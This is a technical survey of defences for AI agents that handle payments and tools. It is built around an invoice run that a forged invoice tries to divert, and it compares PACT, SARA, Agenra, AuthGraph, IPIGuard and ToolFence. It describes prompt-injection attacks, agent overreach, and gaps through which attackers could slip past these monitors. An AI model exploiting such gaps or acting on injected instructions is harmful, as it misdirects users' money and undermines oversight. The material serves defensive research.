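Under the AP2 specification, the credential provider and, where one is involved, the network must check a payment against every limit in the mandate. To check a budget, they need to know how much the agent has already spent, so they must either keep the total or have reliable access to it. The agent stores its own mandates and receipts, but AP2 treats the agent as a potential attacker, so its records would be a poor basis for the decision.

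Kodathala and colleagues tested AP2's reference implementation and found that it counts earlier payments toward a budget only if the developer who installs it stores those payments and supplies them to the check. Otherwise, two payments that are each below the budget will both pass, even if together they exceed it. In the invoice run, a budget of 4,500 euros would then be just another limit on each payment.

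An open mandate can list several payment methods, perhaps a card from one company and an account with another, so more than one company may be checking payments. Unless the companies share a total of what the agent has spent, it could spend the whole budget with each. AP2 reduces the risk of double spending by forbidding the agent to present another open mandate until it receives a rejection for the previous one, but this relies partly on the agent following the rule.

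For a company paying its own invoices, the simplest arrangement is for the software that sends the money to keep the total. All three payments pass through that software, and the agent does not need write access to its records.

### Approving a payment before the amount is known

This problem is older than AI agents. Hotels and petrol stations often need a customer to approve a payment before anyone knows the amount. The European Union's second Payment Services Directive (PSD2), from 2015, has two articles on such cases.

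Article 75 covers card payments that the payee starts. If the final amount isn't known when the payer consents to the payment, the payer's bank may block money in the account only if the payer has agreed to the exact sum to be blocked. The bank must release the money without undue delay once it learns the final amount.

Article 76 gives the payer a right to a refund for a payment started by or through the payee, such as a direct debit, if the authorisation didn't state the exact amount and the amount was more than the payer could reasonably have expected. What the payer could reasonably have expected depends on their past spending, the contract and the circumstances.

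This second test resembles the purpose reading of an approval. Someone has to judge what the payer had in mind, and a payment of 11,800 euros to a supplier that usually charges about 1,200 would probably fail. But the bank makes that judgement after the payment, when it can consider the evidence and reverse the transaction. An agent deciding whether to pay lacks the bank's detachment and its power to reverse the payment. The refund right also wouldn't cover the invoice run if the agent pays by ordinary bank transfer, because it doesn't apply to payments the payer starts.

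The European rules on authentication are stricter. As Kodathala and colleagues describe them, remote payments require *dynamic linking*, which means that the code authorising a payment must be tied to its amount and payee, the payer must see both, and changing either makes the code invalid. Approval of the exact payment to Alder could serve as such a code, but approval of the invoice plan before the agent has opened the mailbox could not, because the approver hasn't seen any amounts.

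The European Commission proposed replacing PSD2 in 2023, so anyone who relies on these rules should check which text is in force.

### Whether people write useful limits

All of this assumes that users can choose sensible limits. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) suggests that many won't commit themselves in advance.

Yan recruited people in the United States who didn't work in the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through the same day of 18 actions, which included dealing with email and a trip to the airport. The user's instructions required 11 of the actions. The other seven were *overreach*, actions that went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages.

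There were three ways of giving permission:

- **Approval of each action.** The participant allowed or denied all 18.
- **Model review.** A language model had decided beforehand which actions could run and which needed the participant's approval.
- **User-written rules.** Before the day began, the participant chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information. Five actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

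These are the results for the 113 people in the main sample, before statistical adjustment:

| | Approval of each action | Model review | User-written rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach approved when the participant was asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Questions during the day | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time spent on decisions and rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

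After adjustment, user-written rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approval of each action did, with a 95% interval from 8.1 to 32.1 points. They blocked 14.5 points less than model review did, but that difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Participants completed most of the required actions under all three designs.

The main sample was not fully randomised. Yan assigned the first 94 participants at random and then, because only 16 of them were in the group with user-written rules, recruited more people for that group alone. The later recruits don't explain the result, since user-written rules blocked 25.0 points less overreach than approval of each action among the first 94 participants.

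Participants mostly avoided deciding in advance. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. The "ask" rules sent 199 overreach actions back to participants, who approved 133. "Allow" rules let only 15 overreach actions run automatically, and "never" rules blocked 31.

It is harder to explain why participants in this group approved so much more overreach when asked. They approved buying $12 travel insurance in 61% of cases, compared with 35% for people who approved each action. Perhaps writing the rules made them feel they had already dealt with the risks. Yan's data can't show this, partly because people who chose "never" didn't see the questions for that category. Participants reported feeling similarly in control under all three designs, so their sense of control didn't reflect how well they were protected.

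The study did not test numerical limits like the ones in the invoice envelope. Its categories were broad, and most contained both required actions and overreach, so a "never" rule could have blocked something useful. That doesn't fully explain why participants chose "ask", because 23 of the 35 chose it for private information, where every action was overreach. However, they couldn't have known that when they wrote the rule.

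A numerical limit might not have done better. A limit of 20 dollars per purchase would have blocked the lounge pass and allowed the travel insurance, although the user had asked for neither. The invoice run is easier because the user has named the three recipients and only the amounts are missing. Limits seem to work best when the user has settled what the agent should do and only has to decide how much.

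Yan also suggests that the approval screen preview typical actions that would come back as questions under the proposed limits. For the invoice envelope, the screen could apply those limits to last month's payments. If Cedar's invoice is usually around 2,300 euros, the user would see that a limit of 2,000 would stop it.

### Limits from organisations and models

If users are reluctant to write limits, somebody else can draft them. For payments, the user's organisation is an obvious choice, since many companies already limit how much an employee may spend alone. An organisation can also set limits that span several runs. The total of 4,500 euros applies to one run, so an agent that carried out the plan twice could spend 9,000. ASU's default total covers everything a user's agents change, send or spend within ten minutes, up to five actions or 200 dollars. Beyond that, the user must give a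 fresh approval, which no existing grant can replace.

There is some evidence that a policy written once can work, but it comes from a simulation by Kodathala and colleagues, who modelled users as more likely to approve an attack with every question they answered. Attacks succeeded in 62% of sessions when the system never asked, 35% when it asked about everything and 31% when it asked only about amounts and new payees. The ranking changed when the researchers varied their assumptions about fatigue. Most successful attacks under the selective policy used actions that it allowed without a question, so an organisation writing such a policy has to choose those actions carefully.

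Models can adapt limits to the task. In AP2, for example, the agent already drafts the open mandate and the user approves it. The model review in Yan's study is indirect evidence that a model can tell which actions to ask the user about. It let eight required actions run and sent three other required actions and all seven overreach actions to the participants for approval. Under the rules that users had written, by contrast, 15 overreach actions ran without a person's approval. However, the study tested the review with only one model on one scripted day, nobody tried to deceive the model, and participants approved nearly half of the overreach it flagged.

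Models are less reliable at applying broad categories to unfamiliar tools. Yan also tested a model that assigns tools to categories based on their descriptions. In a simulation with a "never" rule for each category, the model let through 14% of the tools that the rules should have blocked. When asked repeatedly about ten difficult tools, it gave inconsistent answers for half of them. A limit of 2,000 euros avoids this problem because ordinary software can compare two numbers.

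Turning one decision into a general rule is also risky. The Janus system does this for permissions, but in a simulation Yan cites, a rule that suited one case didn't always fit a later one. Yan suggests letting the system propose a narrow rule after several similar approvals for the user to confirm, such as allowing messages to one recipient while still asking about new ones.

A model must draft limits before it reads the invoices. If it had seen a forged invoice for 11,800 euros, it might suggest a limit of 12,000 euros, and the forger would in effect have set the limit. The model can instead base the limit on past payments in the company's own records, which is close to how PSD2 judges what a payer could reasonably expect. For Cedar, that might give a limit of 2,500 euros.

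An organisation can combine these approaches. It sets a ceiling that nobody can raise during a run, a model proposes a limit for each supplier within that ceiling, and the user confirms or lowers each one. The user then has three suggested figures to check, which is easier than inventing them. If several limits apply to the same payment, the software should enforce the strictest, as Yan's prototype does when rules conflict.

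## Checking where an open value came from

A value can meet every limit and still be one the user would never have chosen. Suppose the envelope in the invoice run had checked only the format of each account number, such as its length and country code, instead of comparing it with the register. The account on Birch's invoice would then pass, and because the payment already meets the other three limits, the money would go to an account chosen by whoever wrote the invoice.

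A lower ceiling wouldn't help, because nothing is wrong with the amount. The software needs to check who supplied the account.

### A source rule for each argument

A source rule states which tools or records may supply an argument and which may not. The user can approve such rules together with the plan, because they don't mention any unknown values. For the invoice plan, they could look like this:

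| Argument | May come from | May not come from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Supplier to pay | The user's request | Any email or invoice |
| Account | The register's entry for that supplier | The invoice, any email or the model's own guess |
| Amount | The total due on that supplier's invoice | Any other text, including the covering email |
| Recipient of the summary | The user's request | Any tool result |
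| Text of the summary | The payment records | The wording of an invoice |

The amount still needs a ceiling, because it can only come from the invoice.

To enforce these rules, software needs each value's *provenance*, the record of which sources and steps it came from. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of such records, lists what to keep for each tool call: the tool, its arguments, its output and how that output affected later actions. The trusted and untrusted labels from the first section record much less detail; they can show that an account number is untrusted, but not which document it came from.

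### PACT: different requirements for different arguments

Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security*, consider a user who asks an agent to summarise a web page and email the summary to their boss. The page has to supply the body of the email but must not supply the recipient. A rule that doesn't distinguish between the parts of the call can't express this. It either refuses every email containing untrusted text, which blocks the summary, or accepts such emails, which lets text on the page redirect them. The researchers prove that any monitor using such a rule must fail in one of these two ways, and the proof is essentially this example in formal notation.

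Their system, PACT, gives each argument one of six roles:

- **Target:** where the action goes, such as a recipient, a web address or a bank account.
- **Command:** something the tool will execute, such as a database query.
- **Credential:** a password or key.
- **Content:** text that the action carries, such as the body of an email.
- **Selector:** which object the tool should use.
- **Control:** an option that changes how the tool behaves.

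There are four levels of trust, which are, from highest to lowest, fixed values from the system itself, the user's instructions, tool outputs and external content. Each argument has a minimum level and may have a list of forbidden sources. Every value v carries its set of sources O(v) and its trust level τ(v). When a tool combines two values, the new value keeps all the sources and takes the lower level:

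O(v) = O(v₁) ∪ O(v₂)

τ(v) = min(τ(v₁), τ(v₂))

PACT checks every argument just before the tool runs. It blocks the call if a value's trust is too low, if any of its sources is forbidden, or if another required check is missing.

The set of sources preserves a value's history as the value passes through several tools. If one tool summarises a web page and another turns the summary into a configuration file, the page is still among the file's sources. Removing this history lowered PACT's security score from 100% to 80% in a controlled test.

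In the invoice run, PACT would treat the account as a target, which by default needs at least the trust level of a user's instruction. That would stop the payment to the account on Birch's invoice. But the register is a tool, and its output also ranks below the user's instructions, so the defaults would stop the payments to Alder and Cedar too. To allow those payments, a developer would have to declare that the register may supply accounts. In PACT, a trusted procedure can also issue a certificate that waives one failed requirement for particular roles, while the value keeps its original sources. Such a certificate is much narrower than endorsement in PRUDENTIA, which made a whole text trusted for any later use.

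When the researchers supplied the correct roles and sources, PACT made the right decision in all 17 of its main test scenarios. This result and the proofs both show that the rule works when its inputs are right. The proofs assume that the software never loses a source and that every role is correct.

Getting those inputs right is harder. For 20 real tools, software and a language model correctly identified 87.1% of the roles and 77.4% of the sources. Some errors only block useful calls, but others are dangerous. In a test where every target was mislabeled as content, PACT's security score fell to 40%.

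Fan and colleagues also ran the automatic version on AgentDojo with five models. With the three strongest, no attack succeeded, and agents completed 38.1% to 46.4% of tasks, compared with 46.4% to 59.8% without a defence and about 30% with CaMeL. But the test had only 27 attack tasks, and only one to three of them succeeded against the unprotected agents. The result is better evidence that agents can still do useful work with PACT than that PACT stops attacks.

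For a small set of tools, a person can check the roles. In a week-long trial with 15 tools, setting up PACT's rules took 75 minutes. PACT then blocked all 13 attacks and none of the 267 legitimate calls.

### SARA: treating instructions differently from facts

PACT looks at what an argument does. SARA, the system in *When Tool Outputs Become Commands*, also looks at whether a value arrived as a plain fact or as part of an instruction. It puts the distinction between filling in and enlarging an approval into practice as follows:

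1. **Record what the user authorised.** SARA turns the request into a list of permitted effects, operations and recipients, plus any values the user gave. It doesn't fix the sequence of tool calls.
2. **Test each result for instructions.** A separate model sees the result and the list of tools, but not the user's goal. It judges whether the result alone would prompt a particular action. An email address given as contact information would not. If the text says to forward a report to that address, SARA records the sending tool, the recipient argument and the address.
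3. **Keep the mark.** This record lasts until the task ends, however many ordinary steps follow. It doesn't block anything by itself, because a legitimate website can also give instructions. From then on, SARA fully reviews every call with outside effects and some calls that only read data.
4. **Log successful calls.** SARA keeps a separate log of calls that it allowed and that succeeded. A later call can use a value from this log, such as a file's identifier. Failed calls and the agent's own statements don't count.
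5. **Look for independent support.** The call's goal must be within the user's request. Its place in the chain must make sense, meaning that the objects it depends on came from earlier successful calls that served the task. Each argument must come from the user or the log, or be a harmless default. If any of this is missing, SARA rejects the call and gives the agent the reason, so that it can try another way.
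6. **Don't count repetition as support.** If a value first arrived in a marked instruction, its later appearance in the log can't justify it. Only the user's request can.

The last rule closes a loophole. Suppose an email tells the agent to send a report to a stranger's address. The agent saves the address in a note and then reads the note. The address now appears in the output of a successful call, but the stranger still chose it.

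Invoices are hard for SARA to handle. An invoice that says "please pay 940 euros to this account" would probably get a mark, and Birch's payment would then fail because nothing else supports the account. But a forged invoice might only list the account under "bank details", which looks like an ordinary fact. If nothing else in the run has a mark, SARA doesn't start its full review and the payment goes ahead. The researchers place harm that comes from data alone outside SARA's scope.

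Alder has the opposite problem. If its invoice contains a request for payment, SARA marks the account even though it is correct. When the agent later finds the same account in the register, this counts as repetition and can't support the payment. The agent could avoid this by reading the register before it opens the mailbox, since the look-up needs only the suppliers' names. Whether Alder gets paid could therefore depend on the order of two harmless steps. Reordering them wouldn't help with the amount, which appears only on the invoice.

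### What SARA stopped and what it cost

The researchers tested SARA with two models on AgentDojo and on AgentDyn, the benchmark of tasks that require planning during the run. Task completion in this table is for runs without attacks:

| Benchmark and model | Attack success: no defence | Attack success: SARA | Attack success: CaMeL | Tasks completed: no defence | Tasks completed: SARA | Tasks completed: CaMeL |
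| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o-mini | 15.79% | 0.06% | 0.11% | 72.46% | 66.67% | 40.94% |
| AgentDyn, GPT-4o-mini | 16.07% | 0.17% | 0.12% | 65.01% | 56.03% | 25.30% |
| AgentDojo, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 33.28% | 0.62% | 0.28% | 87.68% | 81.16% | 71.74% |
| AgentDyn, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 30.91% | 0.63% | 0.21% | 78.96% | 67.14% | 49.41% |

At most 0.63% of attacks succeeded against SARA, which reduced the task completion rate by 5.8 to 11.8 percentage points. CaMeL stopped slightly more attacks in three of the four settings, but its reduction in task completion was larger, at 15.9 to 39.7 points. With GPT-4o-mini, SARA also processed about twice as much input text as the unprotected agent.

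CaMeL's results on AgentDyn in this experiment look very different from those of Li and colleagues, who found that it completed no tasks. They used 60 tasks and this experiment used 141, so the results can't be compared directly, but the difference is a reason not to rely on any single figure for CaMeL.

The researchers also removed parts of SARA one at a time. These are the attack success rates:

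| Version of SARA | AgentDojo | AgentDyn |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Complete | 0.06% | 0.17% |
| Without marks for instructions | 3.37% | 3.02% |
| Without the final check on arguments | 2.49% | 2.73% |
| Without the rule about repetition | 0.65% | 0.75% |
| Without the log of successful calls | 0.00% | 0.12% |

The check on arguments matters because an attack can replace only the recipient and leave the task and the tool unchanged. Removing the log made SARA slightly safer, but agents completed 10 to 13 percentage points fewer tasks under attack because they could no longer justify values they had found legitimately.

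These are good results, but SARA relies on models for its important judgements, which the researchers acknowledge can be too lenient or too strict. If the isolated model misses an instruction, later calls may not get the full review. If the reviewing model interprets the user's request too broadly, it may accept a recipient the user never meant. Judgements that are too strict block legitimate calls, and the agent then has to find another route, which weaker agents often can't do. With Llama 3.3 70B on AgentDyn, task completion fell from 51.5% to 38.3%.

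The attacks also used only four fixed wordings, such as text posing as a system message. Someone who knew how SARA worked could try to write an instruction that its isolated model would treat as a fact.

### Agenra: fixed rules and exact identities

*Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) uses no model judgements. It describes a language in which a developer writes rules before the task begins. A program written in Lean, a language that can also check mathematical proofs, then applies those rules to every call.

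In Agenra's main example, an agent must extract the public fields of a private report, look up Alice's address and send her the result once. Agenra gives every stored result its own *handle*, an identifier the agent uses to refer to it. Two results have different handles even if their contents are identical.

A rule can require the email body to come from the tool that extracts the public fields. The body passes if that tool produced it, or if an operation the developer listed in advance, such as copying, produced it from a single value that passes. The same text from another tool fails, and so does a copy that merges several different values.

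Agenra handles the address slightly differently. The developer names one look-up and one field of its result, and Agenra stores the address it finds there. Agenra allows email only to that exact address. If a later look-up returns a different address, Agenra accepts neither address for the rest of the task.

For the invoice run, the developer could name the register look-up as the source of each supplier's account. Agenra would then block payment to the account on Birch's invoice, whether the invoice included a payment request or only listed bank details. Alder's payment would pass the account check, and the agent could read the invoice and the register in either order.

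Agenra can also require a person to approve an exact call, including the operation, the values and their handles. If the agent recomputes a summary and gets the same text, the new text has a new handle and needs fresh approval, because its history may differ from that of the text the person approved. Each approval can be used only once, even if the tool then fails, and it doesn't override the other rules.

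This affects the earlier advice to read values again just before a payment. If the user has approved 1,180 euros for Alder and the agent reads the invoice again, the second 1,180 has a different handle. Software should compare the two figures and then pay using the original handle. If the agent put the new handle into the payment, it would have to ask the user again.

Shivakumar and colleagues prove that if Agenra accepts a call, each argument with an origin rule has the required origin according to Agenra's records. They also prove that every call needing approval uses up one matching, unused approval. The proofs assume that the records include everything a value depended on, that calls run one at a time and that no call bypasses Agenra. The proofs don't cover the Python code that connects the Lean program to the tools.

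Developers also can't use the proofs to find out that a rule is missing. The rule about the email's body checks only which tool produced the body. If an attacker's text goes into the extraction tool, the output still passes unless a second rule restricts that tool's input.

The experiments with live agents are less informative than the proofs, because the researchers ran them before adding origin rules. In one test, attacks caused an unprotected agent to send the raw report in 15 of 20 runs. Agenra prevented all of these, but so did a simpler handwritten check. The researchers later replayed five calls that the original rules had wrongly allowed, and the new origin rule rejected all five.

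### Birch's account under the three systems

None of the papers tests the invoice run, but their rules suggest what would happen to each account:

| Case | PACT | SARA | Agenra |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Birch's invoice asks for payment to a new account | Stops the payment | Probably stops the payment | Stops the payment |
| Birch's invoice only lists the new account | Stops the payment | May let it through | Stops the payment |
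| Alder's account matches the register | Allows it once the developer has approved the register as a source | May depend on which document the agent reads first | Allows it |

For payments, a fixed rule that only the register may supply an account seems better. The developer already knows which record to use, so a model doesn't need to judge it again each month. SARA is more useful when nobody can list the right sources beforehand, as in many AgentDyn tasks. Two systems from later in 2026 also check calls just before a tool runs. *ToolFence* applies fixed rules to sensitive arguments, and *PACE* considers the proposed call together with the user's request and where the call's values came from.

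### Free text

A source rule for an email's recipient can name one record, but the body often has to contain text from outside. *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Ameur, Mendes and Bouzefrane, 2026) describes IntentFlow, a system that checks both where a value came from and whether it matches what the user asked for. IntentFlow stopped all 134 attacks on arguments such as recipients and file paths, but 24 of the 32 attacks on content and similar fields succeeded, including every attack on an email's subject, an event's description or a file's contents.

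PACT's guarantee doesn't cover harmful content in a permitted field either. In the invoice run, the summary could go to the right finance lead and still contain a sentence from Birch's invoice: "Our bank details have changed, please update your records." The recipient might well act on it, because the email would come from a colleague's agent. The fixed wording with blanks described earlier prevents this by keeping the invoice's sentences out of the email.

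### Values that combine several sources

Suppose Cedar billed in Swiss francs and the agent converted the amount to euros. The result would depend on the invoice and on an exchange rate from the bank. PACT would list both sources and treat the result as external, which is cautious but doesn't show whether the calculation was right. In Agenra, the developer could require the euro amount to come from the conversion tool, but would need another rule for the amount entered into the tool.

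Tracking a value's origin is harder when a language model combines the data, because it writes new text instead of copying a stored value. *APEX* (2026) warns that provenance labels can be lost or diluted as a result. It proposes a contract, written before the run, that states which tool call a value must come from and how later values depend on it. Before the agent acts, software checks whether the proposed value follows from the recorded results. APEX also plants unique tokens in untrusted text. If one appears in a proposed call, the agent has used information in a way the contract doesn't allow. No attack succeeded on five of six benchmarks, and 0.56% succeeded on the sixth.

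Errors are still possible. If the contract specifies only "the amount on the invoice", both the net amount and the total fit. APEX then has a model choose between them, and its guarantee assumes that the model chooses correctly.

### Trusted records that are wrong

A source check accepts a wrong value if it comes from a trusted source. In an example from Ameur and colleagues, a user asks an agent to send a summary to their manager, and the agent picks the legal team's address from the company directory. The directory is trusted and there was no attack, but the summary goes to the wrong people.

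The researchers built 50 cases in which the wrong value came from trusted material. A check based only on the value's source let all 50 through. IntentFlow stopped all 50 and allowed all 50 matching legitimate tasks, partly because it has a list that translates phrases such as "my manager" into addresses. The test favoured IntentFlow because the researchers gave it a correct interpretation of each request and compiled the list by hand.

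Comparing values with the request doesn't help if the record is out of date. The user wrote only "Birch", so an old account in the register still matches the request. Someone has to check the account against a second source, such as by calling a number from an earlier contract. Software could also hold a payment if the registered account has changed since the last payment.

An attacker might also get a false account into the register before the payment, as in the earlier example where an invoice leads the agent to edit Birch's entry. If the payment happens in a later run, SARA has no record that the account came from an invoice, because it clears its marks when a task ends. The simplest solution is not to let the agent edit the register.

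When a source check is inconclusive, the agent can ask the user. Ameur and colleagues tested this on 30 legitimate requests involving web addresses, many of which IntentFlow couldn't confirm. IntentFlow completed 14 of the requests when it blocked every unclear case and 28 when it could ask the user, but the researchers assumed the user would always answer correctly.

### Honest mistakes

A source check also misses many of the agent's own mistakes. Suppose the agent pays Cedar the 1,180 euros owed to Alder. The amount comes from an invoice and the account comes from the register, so both arguments have a permitted source. To catch this mistake, the rules must also require the account and the amount to belong to the same supplier, as in the table at the start of this section.

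Misreading 1,180 as 1,810 would also pass, because the invoice is still the source. Software could catch this error by searching a text version of the invoice for the exact figure. The search wouldn't catch the agent choosing the net amount instead of the total, because the net amount is also on the invoice.

The source of a value also can't show whether a payment is due. If a colleague has already paid Cedar by hand, the invoice and the register still supply the correct account and amount for a second payment.

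## Stopping when a run departs from its plan

A second payment to Cedar can have the right amount, account and sources, so checks on individual values won't stop it. Software also has to compare the run with the plan the user approved and stop the run if it differs. Somebody then has to decide what to do with the half-finished run.

### Five kinds of divergence

A *divergence* is any difference between the run and the approved plan. Suppose the plan allows one payment per supplier, sets a limit of 2,500 euros per payment, and assumes that each invoice's account matches the register. The invoice run could then diverge in these ways:

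| Kind of divergence | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Unplanned tool | The agent edits Birch's entry in the company register |
| Changed order | The agent pays Alder before looking up Alder's account |
| Extra repetition | A reminder has Alder's invoice attached, and the agent starts to pay it again |
| Value outside its limits | Alder's invoice asks for 11,800 euros |
| False assumption | Birch's invoice and the register list different accounts |

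A departure from the plan isn't always harmful. If the agent looks up Cedar's account twice when the plan called for one lookup, nobody would want the run to stop. A run can also follow the planned steps exactly and still pay a thief.

### How software can detect them

The simplest method is to compare the run with the plan's structure. Software keeps the list of planned steps, records which have run and counts repetitions. This can detect the first three kinds of departure in the table without a language model. It misses the other two, because a payment of 11,800 euros uses the same tool at the same point as a payment of 1,180. It also can't distinguish a harmless extra step from a dangerous one.

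Software can also check conditions before and after each step. Before a payment, it can check that the accounts match, the invoice is still unpaid and the amount is within the limit. Afterwards, it can check that the bank's records show one payment of 1,180 euros to Alder. The later check can't prevent a wrong payment, but it can stop the agent from carrying on as if a failed payment had worked. Neither check covers conditions that nobody wrote down.

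Yang, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Task-State Governance*, use conditions of this kind for agents that operate applications through the screen. The user specifies what should change and what should stay the same. For instance, postponing a briefing should change the calendar entry and the team announcement, but not a flight that somebody has already booked. A separate model, which doesn't see the agent's reasoning, then checks fresh screenshots. The task counts as complete only if

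S_observed ⊨ S_desired and S_observed ⊨ S_preserve

What the screen shows must therefore satisfy both lists. If the user had asked to keep the register unchanged, an agent that made three correct payments but also edited Birch's entry would fail. The checking model also looks for evidence that the agent made the change itself, so an invoice that a colleague had already paid wouldn't count as the agent's payment. But the checking model can check only what appears on the screen.

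A language model can also judge whether a departure makes sense. This helps with steps nobody anticipated, such as looking up an exchange rate because Cedar billed in Swiss francs. But a model can misjudge a step, and text written by an attacker may influence it.

### AuthGraph: a planned sequence with set points for replanning

Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Aligning Provenance with Authorization*, describe AuthGraph, which combines a planned sequence of tools with source rules like those in the previous section. It works as follows:

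1. A planning model sees the user's request and the list of tools, but no results. It writes the expected sequence of tools and the permitted sources for each sensitive argument.
2. The planner marks any step after which the agent may need a new plan, and lists the tools that the new plan may use.
3. During the run, a checker compares each call with the next planned step. If the tool appears nowhere in the plan or these lists, a model decides whether the call is a harmless extra or looks suspicious. Once the planned steps have run out, software blocks such tools without consulting a model.
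4. For permitted tools, software searches the output of the permitted source for the exact value. If it can't find the value, a model decides.

In the paper's main example, a user asks an agent to book a flight and hotel for a conference. A malicious hotel listing contains instructions to use a particular flight code and visit a web page. The agent also checks the user's calendar, which wasn't in the plan, and AuthGraph allows this as a helpful extra. It blocks the visit to the web page, and it blocks the flight booking because the flight code came from the hotel search instead of the flight search.

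At a marked replanning point, the planner sees the latest result, which could contain an attacker's text. Software therefore rejects the new plan if it uses a tool outside the list. In the invoice run, the designer could put a replanning point after the register look-up and let the planner ask the user a question but not edit the register. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might still misuse the tools on the list.

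AuthGraph is less strict about order and repetition. If the agent uses a planned tool at an unexpected point, AuthGraph goes straight to checking the arguments, and it doesn't limit how often the agent uses the tool. So it would probably allow the second payment to Alder, because the amount is on the invoice and the account is in the register.

The model that checks arguments is also lenient. Its instructions are to reject a value only if it can quote a sentence from the permitted source that is an injected instruction to use that value, and not to check arithmetic. If the agent misread 1,180 as 1,810, the exact search would fail, but the model would probably accept the payment because it would have no such sentence to quote. Read literally, the instructions also seem to let the false flight code through, because the flight results contain no injected text. A designer who copies AuthGraph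 should make the result of the exact search final for account numbers and amounts.

Each part of the checker seems to help. On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, 1% of attacks succeeded against the complete system. The success rate was 12% without the automatic block, 21% without the check on tool names, and 18% without the check on sources.

The reported results exclude attacks in which an attacker had changed a source that the user told the agent to rely on. For example, a user asks the agent to invite Alice using the details in a file, and the file now contains the attacker's address. Wang and colleagues regard this as the user's misplaced trust, not a failure of AuthGraph. Only two of 60 samples were affected, so the exclusion hardly changes the results. But a forged invoice would be a similar case, because the user has told the agent to take the amount from it.

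### IPIGuard: a graph of dependencies

In *IPIGuard* (An, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a model writes the plan as a graph. Each node is a tool call, and an arrow from one node to another means the later call needs the earlier result. The planner marks arguments whose values aren't available yet as unknown and states their type. The agent then makes each call after the calls it depends on, and a model fills in the unknown arguments from the results.

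During the run, the agent may add calls that only read information, but not calls that change anything. In the invoice run, it could look for a missing attachment but couldn't edit the register. If the plan contained one payment node for each supplier, the agent couldn't add a second payment to Alder.

An and colleagues argue that extra reads are safe even if an attacker caused them. For example, they consider a visit to an attacker's web page harmless, though AgentDojo can count it as a successful attack. Their view seems too optimistic, because a web address can carry private information to whoever runs the site. The list of "read-only" tools should therefore probably exclude anything that contacts an outside server.

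Even with a fixed graph, an attacker can change the arguments of a planned call. To counter this, IPIGuard has the model write a separate tool call for any instruction it finds in a result. IPIGuard doesn't run that call but returns a message saying that it succeeded. With the instruction apparently handled, the model can then fill in the original call for the user's task. With GPT-4o-mini and one common type of attack, this reduced the attack success rate from 4.77% to 0.64%.

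This wouldn't help with a forged invoice that only lists an account under "bank details", because the invoice contains no instruction to divert. IPIGuard also has no rule for choosing between Birch's two accounts, so the model would choose.

### ToolFence: a refused call becomes a proposal

*ToolFence* keeps a stricter count of what the agent may still do. Before the run, a model turns the user's request into a set of permissions. Each one specifies a tool, the permitted value or source for every sensitive argument, the stage of the task and the number of uses. Ordinary software then allows a call only if

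stage correct ∧ tool correct ∧ arguments correct ∧ κ > 0

where κ is the number of uses left. It reserves a use before the call runs. If the call succeeds, the use is gone, and if the call definitely didn't happen, the use becomes available again. If nobody knows what happened, the use stays reserved. This is a sensible rule for payments, because an agent that gets no reply from the bank might otherwise pay Alder again.

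The initial permissions may leave out a step that the task needs. Suppose the agent tries to email Birch to ask about the new account. ToolFence blocks the call but can record it as a *pending proposal*, with the tool, the exact arguments and the current stage. The proposal itself doesn't permit the call. A reviewer, which was a separate model in the experiments, can reject or approve it. Approval adds a permission for those exact arguments with a limited number of uses. The agent then has to make the call again, and software checks it like any other.

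In the invoice run, the user should be the one to review an email to Birch. The email would do little harm, but the user might prefer to phone, since a reply could come from the forger.

The researchers also tested how precise an approved permission needs to be. They used 285 calls that should have been refused and 227 legitimate ones:

| What the permission fixes | Unauthorised calls allowed |
| --- | --- |
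| Tool only | 89.1% |
| Tool and source of the arguments | 81.1% |
| Tool, source and stage | 41.4% |
| Tool, source, stage and number of uses | 1.8% |

All the legitimate calls passed at every level. The last two improvements look especially large because the researchers had put many wrong-stage and repeated calls in the test. Still, the test shows that the permission "the agent may make payments" restricts an agent very little.

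The review is the weak point because the reviewer may approve a permission that is too broad. On AgentLAB, a benchmark of long attacks, 29.4% of attacks on the Qwen3-max model still succeeded with the defence in place, compared with 76.3% with no defence. These attacks spread instructions over several records until a harmful action looks like a necessary part of the task.

### The five divergences under each system

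The papers don't test the invoice run, but this is what their rules suggest. The table assumes that the plan has one payment per supplier and that only the register may supply an account:

| Divergence | AuthGraph | IPIGuard | ToolFence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The agent edits the register | A model decides, and probably blocks it | Blocks it | Blocks it unless a reviewer approves |
| The agent pays Alder before the look-up | A model decides | Prevents it if the graph shows the dependency | Blocks it |
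| The agent pays Alder twice | Probably allows it | Blocks the second payment | Blocks the second payment |
| Alder's invoice asks for 11,800 euros | Allows it | Allows it | Allows it |
| Birch's accounts differ | May block the invoice's account | Lets the model choose | Blocks the invoice's account |

All three would need an added limit to stop the payment of 11,800 euros. In the last row, AuthGraph and ToolFence can flag the account on Birch's invoice, but both would let the agent pay the account in the register instead. If Birch really has changed banks, the money would go to its old account. Only an explicit condition that the two accounts must match would stop the run.

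### How many harmless runs they stopped

None of the papers counts harmless runs that the system stopped by mistake. The closest measure is how many tasks agents completed when nobody was attacking them:

| System, benchmark and model | Tasks completed: no defence | Tasks completed: with defence | Attack success: no defence | Attack success: with defence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AuthGraph, AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 79% | 76% | 40% | 1% |
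| AuthGraph, AgentDyn, GPT-4o | 53% | 51% | 39% | 2% |
| AuthGraph, AgentDyn, GPT-4o-mini | 50% | 37% | 52% | 2% |
| IPIGuard, AgentDojo, GPT-4o-mini | 68.0% | 67.0% | 13.2% | 0.7% |
| ToolFence, AgentDojo, Qwen3-max | 66.3% | 64.3% | 21.2% | 0.0% |

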